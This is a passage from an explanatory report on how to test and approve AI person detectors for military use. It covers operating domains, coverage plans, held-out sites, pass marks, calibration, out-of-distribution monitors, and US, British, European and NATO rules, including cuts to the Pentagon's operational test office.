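The testers first write down the operating domain in terms they can check. "Towns in dry regions" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether a place qualifies. A usable description gives the camera model and mounting height, the smallest size in pixels at which the detector must find a person, the kinds of site, the light and weather, and the people who will be there.

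Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define an example domain for a detector that finds runways in pictures from a landing aircraft. The domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within set limits of distance, approach angle and tilt. They found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) fell within those limits, and removed the rest. They couldn't check the weather because the data set had no information about it. The company should therefore note every condition in the domain alongside each recording.

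A domain can exclude fog, or distances over 150 metres, if operators will actually stop relying on the software in those conditions, but a domain that includes a town can't sensibly exclude the children or wounded people who live there.

### Factors and combinations

Next, the testers list the factors that could change performance. For the airfield example, the company chooses five.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
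| --- | --- | --- |
| Site type | airfield, desert road, farmland, village, dense town | 5 |
| Light and season | summer day, winter day, night | 3 |
| Clothing | green uniform, sand-coloured uniform, high-visibility vest, shirt and trousers, long robe, thick coat | 6 |
| Distance | near, middle, far | 3 |
| Posture | standing, walking, crouching, lying | 4 |

These make 5 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 1,080 combinations. Testers leave any impossible ones out of the count, as in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). For example, if the airfields close at night, 72 combinations are impossible and 1,008 remain.

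Distance varies continuously, so testers have to divide it into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, propose making the levels narrow enough that every test within a combination has the same chance of failure. If the detector does much better at 80 metres than at 140, those distances shouldn't share a level.

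Pairwise coverage is a common way to reduce the number of runs. It requires every pair of levels from different factors to appear together in at least one run. The five factors have 173 such pairs, and one run covers ten of them. For instance, a run with a person in a robe crouching at middle distance in a village at night covers robe with village, night with crouching and eight other pairs.

The company needs at least 30 runs, because there are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of site type and clothing group, and each run can cover only one. Thirty runs are enough, because a standard plan of 25 runs covers every pair for five clothing groups, and five more runs add the sixth.

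### What pairwise coverage misses

Pairwise plans come from software testing. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures. But a pairwise plan can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine. There are 120 combinations of site type, clothing and posture, and 30 runs cover only 30 of them. If the detector fails only on people in robes lying down in a dense town, the plan has a three in four chance of missing it. Covering every combination of three factors would take at least 120 runs.

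Such failures are plausible in detectors. In the same 2019 study, a detector's output changed with the combination of vehicle type, vehicle colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, even though nothing had moved. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) suggests covering combinations of as many factors as the budget allows and adding other tests, such as random ones.

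Pairwise plans also ignore how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock and Großmann chose test images for an object detector so that they covered all combinations of two, three or four features. None of these test sets reproduced the developer's stated performance, because they gave rare and common situations roughly equal weight. In a second experiment, with a pedestrian classifier, choosing images according to how common each feature was brought the result much closer to the developer's stated accuracy of 95.5%. They drew those images from the training data, so the experiment supports weighting by frequency but does not confirm the stated accuracy.

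A tester can still spread the runs evenly and apply the weights afterwards. Suppose the site types have the recalls from the earlier five-site example, and the buyer expects to use the detector mostly in built-up places.

| Site type | Recall | Expected share of use | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airfield | 96% | 5% | 4.8 points |
| Desert road | 91% | 10% | 9.1 points |
| Farmland | 84% | 15% | 12.6 points |
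| Village | 78% | 30% | 23.4 points |
| Dense town | 71% | 40% | 28.4 points |
| Weighted average | | 100% | 78.3% |

The plain average is 84%, nearly six points higher than the buyer should expect. If the expected shares are wrong, the testers can recalculate the weighted average without filming anything new.

One run of each combination is also too few to explain a failure. If the detector misses a person in a robe in a town, the cause could be the robe, the town, the light or that volunteer. Each clothing group appears in only five of the 30 runs. If recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for a clothing group is 20/√5, or about 9 points. Three runs of every combination, with different people on different days, would reduce it to about 5. Repeats are most valuable for conditions in which a miss would do the most harm, and for any in which the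 detector did badly the first time.

### Choosing sites, people and cameras

The 30-run plan saves less fieldwork than it appears to, because it still requires 15 visits, one for each pair of site type and light condition. The team would film an average of two runs per visit. Once the volunteers are in place, changing the clothing, distance or posture takes only minutes. At two minutes a run, filming all 72 combinations of those three factors would take less than two and a half hours per visit, and 15 visits would cover all 1,080 combinations. A pairwise plan makes more sense when each run is itself expensive, as with long drone flights.

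If the testers film all 72 runs in one town, the buyer still cannot tell whether a poor result applies to towns in general or only to that one. It would be better to spread the same 1,080 runs over three sites of each type, visiting each site in all three light conditions and filming 24 runs on each of the 45 visits. Every combination can still appear once, and the company learns how much recall varies between places of the same kind. The testers should draw the sites at random from a list of intended places, because the bound on failures at untested sites depends on random selection.

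The company should also film the same volunteers and outfits at every type of site, so that it can separate the effect of clothing from the effect of place. The following rota does this for six volunteers, with the outfits labelled A to F.

| Site type | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airfield | A | B | C | D | E | F |
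| Desert road | B | C | D | E | F | A |
| Farmland | C | D | E | F | A | B |
| Village | D | E | F | A | B | C |
| Dense town | E | F | A | B | C | D |

Every outfit appears at every site type, and each volunteer wears five of the six outfits. An extra round of filming would let each volunteer wear the sixth. The rota should shift again on later visits so that the same person doesn't always wear the same outfit at a given site.

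Six people can't represent a whole population, so the company also needs local residents of different ages and builds. It should film surrendering and wounded people as separate groups and set aside a day for volunteers to try to evade the detector.

If the company compares two camera models, it should mount them side by side with the same field of view at every site.

### Held-out sites and secret test data

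None of the 15 test sites can be used for training, so a developer that wants local training footage needs other sites for it. Dario and colleagues trained their detector on 22 runways, used five others for validation and tested it on a further 79.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes two ways for an independent evaluator to withhold test data from a developer. The evaluator can send the developer unlabelled images and score the answers, or require the developer to hand over the model for the evaluator to run. The second is safer, because a developer who has the images can label them and train on them.

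A developer can also learn about the test set from scores, even if no image leaves the evaluator's office. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions and each score has its own random error of 2.2 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 4 points too high. The real inflation would probably be smaller, because versions tested on the same recordings share part of their error. The evaluator can limit the problem by restricting the number of submissions and reporting only pass or fail until the end.

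MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends a new test set for each test event or milestone. If that costs too much, the evaluator should at least replace the set once the developer has seen any of its images or used repeated scores to tune the model. Developers often want to retrain on footage collected in service, so the evaluator needs a register of test sites to keep service footage from those places out of the training data.

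MIT Lincoln Laboratory also suggests asking the developer to predict the score in advance. If the developer expects 95% and the evaluator measures 80%, the model has probably fitted its training data too closely, or the developer has misunderstood the operating domain.

### Setting pass marks and reporting the worst condition

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks testers to check that each requirement is testable and that they could build a workable test programme for it. A requirement of "96% accuracy" fails that check. A testable requirement would be that the detector finds at least 90% of people who cross the camera's view, at each site type, with 95% confidence.

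The number of crossings then determines how many misses the testers can allow. The last two columns show how likely a detector is to pass if its true detection rate is 90%, which is just too low to justify approval, and if it is 98%.

| Independent crossings | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at 90% | Chance of passing at 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 77% |
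| 61 | 2 | 5% | 88% |

All three rules protect the buyer equally, but the shortest test would reject a very good detector almost half the time. If testers choose the rule after seeing the results, the buyer loses this protection, because the testers can pick whichever rule the detector happened to pass.

False alarms need a separate pass mark, measured on footage with nobody in it. If a camera raises no false alarms in 24 hours, testers can be 95% confident only that it averages fewer than three a day, which would just meet the American limit for wide-area sensors. Showing that it meets the perimeter limit of one a day would take three days without a false alarm.

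The final report should give the result for every site type, light condition, clothing group, distance and posture, with the worst result in each category beside the weighted average. A detector that finds 78% of people overall but 30% of those lying down isn't fit for finding casualties. A curve of recall against distance is more useful than a single figure because it shows where recall drops below the pass mark. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting similar curves for blur and noise, and reporting both average and worst-case results.

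But the worst result usually exaggerates the problem. If all six clothing groups had a true recall of 90% and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate would average about 84%. The testers should therefore film the worst group again and judge it on the new recordings.

The report should list coverage on a separate line. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) defines coverage as the share of planned checks with a recorded result, pass or fail, giving more weight to checks where failure would do more harm. If the company had tested 150 of the 173 pairs, its unweighted coverage would be 87%. Coverage figures are comparable only between tests of the same operating domain, because a company could otherwise raise its coverage by choosing a narrower domain.

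### Checking confidence scores in service

After approval, conditions keep changing, and the buyer has no labels for most of the images the cameras record. The detector's confidence scores may provide a running estimate of its accuracy, but only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. The US Air Force's target-recognition program was very badly calibrated because it was confident but usually wrong.

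Testers check calibration by grouping boxes with similar scores and counting how many are correct. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common:

| Confidence score | Correct at the airfield | Correct in the town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 61% | 35% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 80% | 52% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 95% | 78% |

A guard in the town who trusts detections scored 0.8 will be wrong about half the time. The company could correct this by converting the scores, so that the software displays 0.52 instead of 0.8. About 400 independent labelled boxes in each score band would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

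Calibration can also differ within a site. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, cite earlier findings that confidence depends on a box's size and position. Scores that are too high for small boxes and too low for large ones can look well calibrated on average, so testers should check calibration separately for each range of box sizes. Even perfect calibration doesn't account for people the detector missed, because they have no box and so no score.

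### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Lee and colleagues developed PLUM, a method that warns when a detector has drawn a box around a kind of object it never learned. PLUM measures how far the network's internal description of whatever is in the box lies from its descriptions of known objects. It then ranks this distance among those for known objects of the same size, treating boxes that touch the edge of the image separately. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but PLUM ranked the giraffe as less familiar than almost every known object in its group. PLUM did not flag a zebra that looked like a horse.

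PLUM was tested on two detectors, one trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and one on driving scenes (BDD100K). The AUROC is the chance that PLUM rates a random unfamiliar object as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar objects.

| Detector trained on | Source of unfamiliar objects | AUROC | Unfamiliar objects accepted |
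| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 91.5% | 44% |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 94.5% | 29% |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 95.1% | 24% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 97.5% | 14% |

PLUM accepted between 14% and 44% of the unfamiliar objects, despite an AUROC above 90%. Most warnings would also be false if unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose a camera produces 1,000 boxes a day and ten of them contain unfamiliar objects. With the figures in the first row, the guards would get about 50 false warnings a day and between five and six correct ones.

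With a single threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar objects, the false-warning rate on the driving scenes ranged from 0% to 37%, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge. Ranking within each of these groups narrowed the range to between 3% and 6%. A company that reports only the average rate could therefore hide that its monitor rejects a third of small or partly visible people.

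As a control similar to the masking experiments, Lee and colleagues also applied PLUM to boxes of empty background, where it should have had nothing to distinguish. In three of the four pairings, the AUROC stayed within 6 points of 50%. For PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages it was 73.5%, so part of the 94.5% came from differences between the two collections of photographs.

PLUM can score only the boxes that the detector draws. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that a detector trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages test pictures. PLUM got its highest score on this pairing. The AUROC and the share of accepted objects both leave out the objects in those pictures, so a detector that misses most unfamiliar objects can still have an excellent score.

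Another approach is to train the detector to find unfamiliar objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add unusual objects to street scenes and trained a detector to label them all as one extra class. They compared it with VOS, a 2022 method that evaluates only the boxes a detector draws.

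| Test set | Recall, VOS | Recall, new method | Precision, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadObstacle | 3% | 85% | 50% |
| RoadAnomaly | 40% | 57% | 26% |
| LostAndFound | 17% | 65% | 33% |

This is a large improvement, and it lowered mean AP on familiar objects by at most about 2 points. But between half and three quarters of the reported objects were false, which might be acceptable on a quiet perimeter but not in a market street.

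### Why the monitor needs its own test at new sites

A monitor can lose accuracy at a new site for the same reasons as the detector it checks. Ilyas and colleagues' detector did worst on RoadAnomaly, whose images come from the web and differ most from the detector's training images in viewpoint and scale. Adding training scenes from the same country and camera setup as LostAndFound raised average precision on that dataset by 3 to 4 points for two of three detectors and lowered it slightly for the third.

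Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that predicts whether a detector has missed a person anywhere in an image. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two sets don't match. They set the threshold on familiar images, so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. They then left the threshold unchanged, as a buyer without local labels would have to.

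| Images | Recall, all images | Recall, accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor removed more than half of the misses on familiar images but only about a sixth in bad weather. The bad-weather result is more relevant than the average across all six kinds of image, which includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos that a military camera is unlikely to record. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that recall is 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but their results support that figure only for familiar ones. A buyer who tested this monitor only at the airfield would trust it far too much elsewhere.

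Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together on the 79 new runways. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and tilt were within the operating domain. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checked for unusual activity inside the network.

| Detector's result | Monitors accepted | Monitors rejected |
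| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 48.7% of images | 31.1% |
| Wrong | 10.5% | 9.7% |

The share of images with an undetected error fell from 20.2% to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected many images that the detector had got right, amounting to 31.1% of all images. Among the accepted images, 17.7% still had errors. If the monitors had rejected the same number of images at random, about 12% of all images would still have had undetected errors, so most of the improvement came from accepting fewer images.

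The third monitor was clearly better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejected on its own had errors. The figures for the other two were 22% and 21%, barely above the overall error rate. The domain monitor is still useful because it stops people from using the software in unapproved conditions. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too much to be ready for safety-critical use.

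The second monitor rejected 95% of the images with strong artificial fog, although the detector was right on 71% of them. This would be reasonable if the domain excludes fog, but otherwise the guards would lose the detector on every foggy morning. At each held-out site, testers should therefore measure how many of the detector's errors a monitor catches and how much correct output it rejects.

Simpler checks can also help. *Aerial AId Closeout Report* (Slagel, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) describes a NASA prototype that monitors software that finds people from a drone and identifies their posture. In one example, the posture label switched rapidly because the person was signalling, a posture for which the software had no label. A monitor could flag such switching without labelled images from the new site.

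### Labelled samples and triggers for retesting

Measuring recall in service requires labelled footage. The labellers need to watch a random sample of all recordings, including those in which the detector found nothing, because a sample of alarms contains no misses. If people appear in 1% of frames, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100 frames with people. Gate logs or another sensor can show when people were probably there, and the labellers can sample more from those times if they correct for the oversampling when they calculate recall.

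Suppose the buyer labels 100 independent crossings a month and expects the detector to find 90% of them. The buyer could order a retest whenever the detector misses 16 or more. If recall is still 90%, the detector will miss that many by chance in about 4% of months, or about once every two years. If recall has fallen to 80%, it will do so in 87% of months. A limit of 11 misses would catch smaller drops but cause a false alarm in almost half of all months.

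Other triggers don't have to wait for a monthly count. The buyer should order a retest when

- the developer retrains or replaces the model
- someone changes the camera, lens or image processing, including by a software update
- users move the detector to a new type of site, or a new group of people arrives
- calibration drifts beyond a limit set in advance
- a monitor starts to reject many more images than it did during testing
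- an intruder finds a way past the detector

The buyer can notice gradual changes by comparing the combinations of conditions in service with those in the test. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure for this, the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. If a month of footage contains 200 different pairs of conditions and 30 of them never appeared in the test, the share is 15%. Labellers should look at footage with those missing pairs first, though a high share doesn't show that the detector is failing.

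The size of the retest can depend on what prompted it. If the model has been retrained, the evaluator can start by running it on the stored test set, which takes little time. A new camera or type of site requires new recordings.

### When full coverage costs too much

Making 45 visits over a full year may cost more than the software. Anaudov, Chua and colleagues call bespoke testing resource-intensive in *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, and according to the Department of Defense guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Even the 1,080 combinations leave out rain, dust, crowds and dirty lenses. There are cheaper options than testing everything, and they save money in different ways.

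A narrower operating domain reduces what the buyer has to show. If the first approval covers only villages and dense towns, by day, at near and middle distance, the combinations fall from 1,080 to 2 × 2 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 192. The minimum for pairwise coverage falls only from 30 runs to 24, but the number of visits falls from 45 to 12. These savings are real only if users respect the limits. An army that runs a daytime detector at night is using it in conditions for which it has not been tested.

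Sequential testing reduces the number of crossings by letting the testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Take the same two detectors as before, a good one that finds 98% of crossings and a poor one that finds 90%. The testers start with a ratio of 1 and update it after every crossing:

- after a detection, they multiply it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09
- after a miss, they multiply it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2

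Testers pass the detector when the ratio reaches 18 and fail it when the ratio falls to 0.105. The detector can pass after 34 detections in a row, or fail after two misses in the first 13 crossings. The poor detector passes about 5% of the time and the good one about 94%. On average, the test takes about 30 crossings for the poor detector and 50 for the good one, compared with 61 for a fixed-length test, although it occasionally runs longer than that. A detector that finds only 70% of targets usually fails after about seven crossings.

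The testers have to fix these limits beforehand. If they check the results after every crossing and stop as soon as the results look good, poor detectors will pass much more often. Sequential testing can't replace visits to several sites.

Staged use replaces part of the test with observation in service. At first, the software records its detections while the guards work as before, and labellers compare its detections with the guards'. The guards then receive its alerts but keep their patrols, and the buyer reduces the patrols only if the detector reaches its pass marks. This tests the detector on real residents, clothes and weather at little extra cost, which a test with volunteers can't do. But surrenders, casualties and determined intruders may not appear for years, so the company still has to stage those. The first stage is also safe only while someone else is doing the detector's job.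 If the buyer has already sent the guards home, the detector's mistakes can harm residents and soldiers.

The buyer in the example should narrow the operating domain first, because that removes most of the visits. The company could then run the sequential test at the dense town it expects to be hardest, where a poor detector would fail within days, and visit the other sites only if the detector passes. Staged use would come last, at sites where the guards can stay. The company could add farmland, night and long distances to the operating domain later, each after its own test.

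## What official rules require before a detector enters service

A test programme gives the buyer evidence, but the testers don't decide whether soldiers may use the detector. Several people share that decision, and each of them answers a different question. In the US armed forces, the division is roughly this:

| Decision | Question | Who answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test report | How well does the system work, and in which conditions? | developmental and operational testers |
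| Safety approval | Are the remaining hazards acceptable? | an official with authority to accept the risk |
| Legal weapons review | Can the armed forces lawfully use this weapon as they intend to? | military lawyers |
| Approval to field | Should units receive the system? | the official in charge of the purchase, and senior leaders for some autonomous weapons |
| Order to use it | Is it right to use it here and now? | the commander and the operator |

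A favourable answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A detector that finds 85% of buried mines may satisfy its testers, but the safety official should reject it if soldiers will walk wherever it marks no mines. Even after lawyers approve a weapon, there may be places, such as a crowded street, where a commander must not use it.

The commander's decision also depends on the earlier ones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior US commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in line with their testing, certification and approval. If a weapon were approved only for open desert, a commander who used it in a town could breach the directive even if it worked there.

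### Legal review and the duty to distinguish civilians

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions to check that a target is military. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 36 requires the treaty's parties, including the UK, to review the legality of new weapons. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed services intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

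To do this review properly, lawyers need to know where the weapon will operate. Suppose a detector labels 95% of fighters as "soldier" and wrongly gives 5% of civilians the same label.

| Place | Fighters | Civilians | Fighters labelled "soldier" | Civilians labelled "soldier" | Share of labels that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front line | 900 | 100 | 855 | 5 | 99% |
| Market town | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

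The error rates are the same in both rows, but in the town five out of six people labelled "soldier" are civilians. An operator there who treated the label as identification would be acting against the evidence. The detector in the airfield example has only the label "person", so it does not help with the distinction the law requires.

A weapons review also can't replace the check before each attack. The review covers the weapon's expected use in general, but the commander and operator must take precautions for each particular attack, based on whatever they can learn about the people in front of them.

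### Is there a general certificate?

None of the military rules described here provides a general certificate for object detectors. A Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) does refer to task-based certifications, but these would apply to a particular job rather than to the software itself.

In the United States, an authorization to operate allows software to run on a military network after a review of its security risks. This approval is easy to mistake for a certificate of performance, because a seller could truthfully call a detector "authorised" even if nobody had measured its recall.

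A general certificate for a detector would be hard to justify. Engineers can test a wing at several speeds and calculate what happens in between because they have a theory of how air flows. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, says that machine learning has no such theory, which makes it difficult to extrapolate beyond the tested conditions. As of May 2026, the page said that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI was not yet available.

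### What the American documents ask for

Three documents matter most for a detector. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has the strictest data requirements.

| Document | Is it binding? | Representative data | New environments | Retesting after change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | yes, for weapon systems | realistic test conditions, but no detailed rules on data sets | new senior review if an autonomous weapon would fall outside its earlier approval | yes, and someone must monitor for changes |
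| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | yes, for systems bought through the defence acquisition system | data should represent operations, and testers must withhold a test set | the withheld set must include unfamiliar examples | the programme must set triggers in advance |
| Developmental test guidebook (2025) | no | advice on evaluating data sets | a warning that results are hard to generalise | advice to keep evaluating as the model changes |

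The Department of Defense guidebook also summarises test strategy frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which cover the model alone, the system that contains it, the people who work with it, and operational testing. The operational framework is also advisory. It applies the usual demand for typical users and realistic missions to AI, but the binding requirements on withheld data and retesting are in the manual.

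The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, so it fits ordinary object detectors well. It distinguishes a test set that developers and testers share from an independent one that developers never receive. The independent set has to reflect operational conditions and contain both familiar and out-of-distribution examples, and it should grow over time. Testers also have to evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its users, and consider what happens when a developer compresses the model to run on other hardware. That last point is relevant to a program like SPOTR, whose range fell when Clark's team changed both its processor and model.

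The programme manager must write down which events will trigger another operational test after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for noticing changes in the design or the environment, and must list the measures to recheck after a change such as a new sensor.

These rules are sensible, but a weak test could satisfy much of their wording. The independent set must have "no common instance" with the developer's data. Two neighbouring video frames are arguably different instances, so a random split of the airfield frames might pass even though nearly every test image had a near-duplicate in training. The withheld set may consist of real images, synthetic images or both. Simulations must be validated separately, but the manual doesn't expressly require real images from a held-out site.

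The manual also does not set a number of sites or a minimum recall. Under it, testers define the operational space and justify their conclusions across all of it, using their own judgement about the standard of evidence. This flexibility makes sense for a document that covers everything from cameras to missile defence, but a buyer who asks only for "compliance with the manual" has not yet specified a level of performance.

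The manual also applies only to purchases through the defence acquisition system and some non-standard programmes, such as missile defence. A base that buys camera software as an ordinary security product should find out which rules apply before assuming that an independent tester will examine the software.

### When a detector becomes part of a weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to anything that isn't a weapon system. The same detector can therefore be subject to very different scrutiny depending on what it is connected to.

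| Use of the detector | Treatment under the directive |
| --- | --- |
| Alerts guards from an unarmed camera | outside the directive |
| Marks possible targets for a gunner, who selects each one | semi-autonomous weapon: testing and legal review |
| Lets a supervised gun select and shoot drones in a sudden attack on an occupied base | autonomous weapon, exempt from senior review but not from testing or legal review |
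| Lets a gun select and shoot people | autonomous weapon: testing, legal review and two senior reviews |

The senior reviews take place before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The reviewers have to verify, among other things, that testing has assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. A test with volunteers who only walk about, as in the story of the Marines and the cardboard box, wouldn't meet that condition.

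The directive requires new reviews of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving from an airfield to a town would probably qualify, but the directive doesn't define how large a change has to be. A developer could argue that a dry airfield is much like a temperate one, and the reviewers would need test results from both to judge the argument.

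In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver covers the section on those reviews and the paragraph that requires them. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere, so they still apply as the directive is worded.

The biggest gap is in the table's first row. A detector on an unarmed surveillance drone may fall outside the directive, even though an officer could later use its output to choose a target. In that case, mislabelling a vehicle would be no less dangerous than if the drone were armed.

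### Revisions in 2026

The 2023 directive may not remain the current version for long. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that, so anyone applying the directive should check for a later edition. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still described the two senior reviews and the urgent-need waiver as current policy.

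The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and called for plans for an AI test range. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. The airfield's 96% is evidence of reliability under one set of conditions, but it gives almost no evidence of robustness.

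A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if a quick rewrite sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Congress may also set its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress on a bill, though a panel's approval doesn't make it law.

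### Britain, Europe, NATO and civil aviation

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets binding policy for the ministry and the armed forces. It covers military AI in general, so unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to an unarmed camera. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

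British military safety practice also relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This suits detectors well because the author must name the environment. A safety case written for the airfield would need a new argument before it could cover a town, and citing a recall of 96% would not be enough.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) reviews standards and test methods for military AI and argues for a more unified approach. The paper doesn't bind member states, and the agency can't approve a detector on their behalf.

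NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life, much like the reliability principle in the American directive. In 2023 NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. But member states still approve their own systems, and a certificate of responsible development wouldn't by itself establish a detector's recall at any particular location.

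Civil aviation is more exact about operating domains and training data. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), developers should describe the operating domain as a set of parameters with ranges, show that the learning data are complete and representative of that domain, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent. They should also provide a quantified limit on how much worse the model might perform on new data than on its development data. The paper is guidance, but it shows what a regulator would expect.

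The airfield company would struggle with such a request. If its operating domain included "dense town", it would have to report that it had no recordings there. Testers following the American manual should also reveal this gap when they justify performance across the operational space, but they would have more freedom in how to describe it.

Civil aviation methods don't fully apply to military detectors. Nobody disguises a runway, and the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator all want the aircraft to stay inside its operating domain, but an enemy has reason to disguise targets and wants the detector to be outside its domain. The civil regulator is also separate from the manufacturer and the airline. An army often buys, tests and approves a system within one ministry, so independence inside that ministry matters more.

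### Cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office

In the United States, much of this independence depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 after failures in weapons testing. The office oversees operational tests of major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. It issued Manual 5000.101.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week, though the office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require, and that these functions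 slowed the delivery of weapons. According to the order, the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

Reports of the size of the cut differ because some count staff and others count authorised positions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the earlier staff at 94 people, 82 of them civilians; a fall from 94 to 45 is 52%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted authorised civilian positions and found a fall from 126 to 30, or 76%. Some of the 126 positions were probably vacant.

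The GAO figures appear in a letter from members of the two armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The signatories want to reverse the cuts and use words such as "purge", but the numbers come from the auditors. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Staff fell faster, so the number of programmes per authorised civilian position rose from 2.1 to 5.8. That ratio excludes military staff and contractors, and the contractors' departure would have added to the load.

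Staff told the GAO that they had been given more programmes, some in areas they didn't know well. For about two months they also had no access to a contractor-managed central store of test data. The GAO concluded that the changes raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Having fewer testers makes it less likely that anyone will record where a detector fails, even though it doesn't make the detector worse.

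The effect on a small camera detector is probably indirect, because such a purchase might never have been on the oversight list. Faster purchasing routes matter more. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which the department uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. The GAO also raised concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. The 2025 order didn't withdraw the manual, but people are still needed to check that programmes follow it.

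### Does the 30-day criterion cover detectors?

In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then using the name Department of War, adopted a new AI strategy. The department told its AI office to arrange with vendors to give users the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026).

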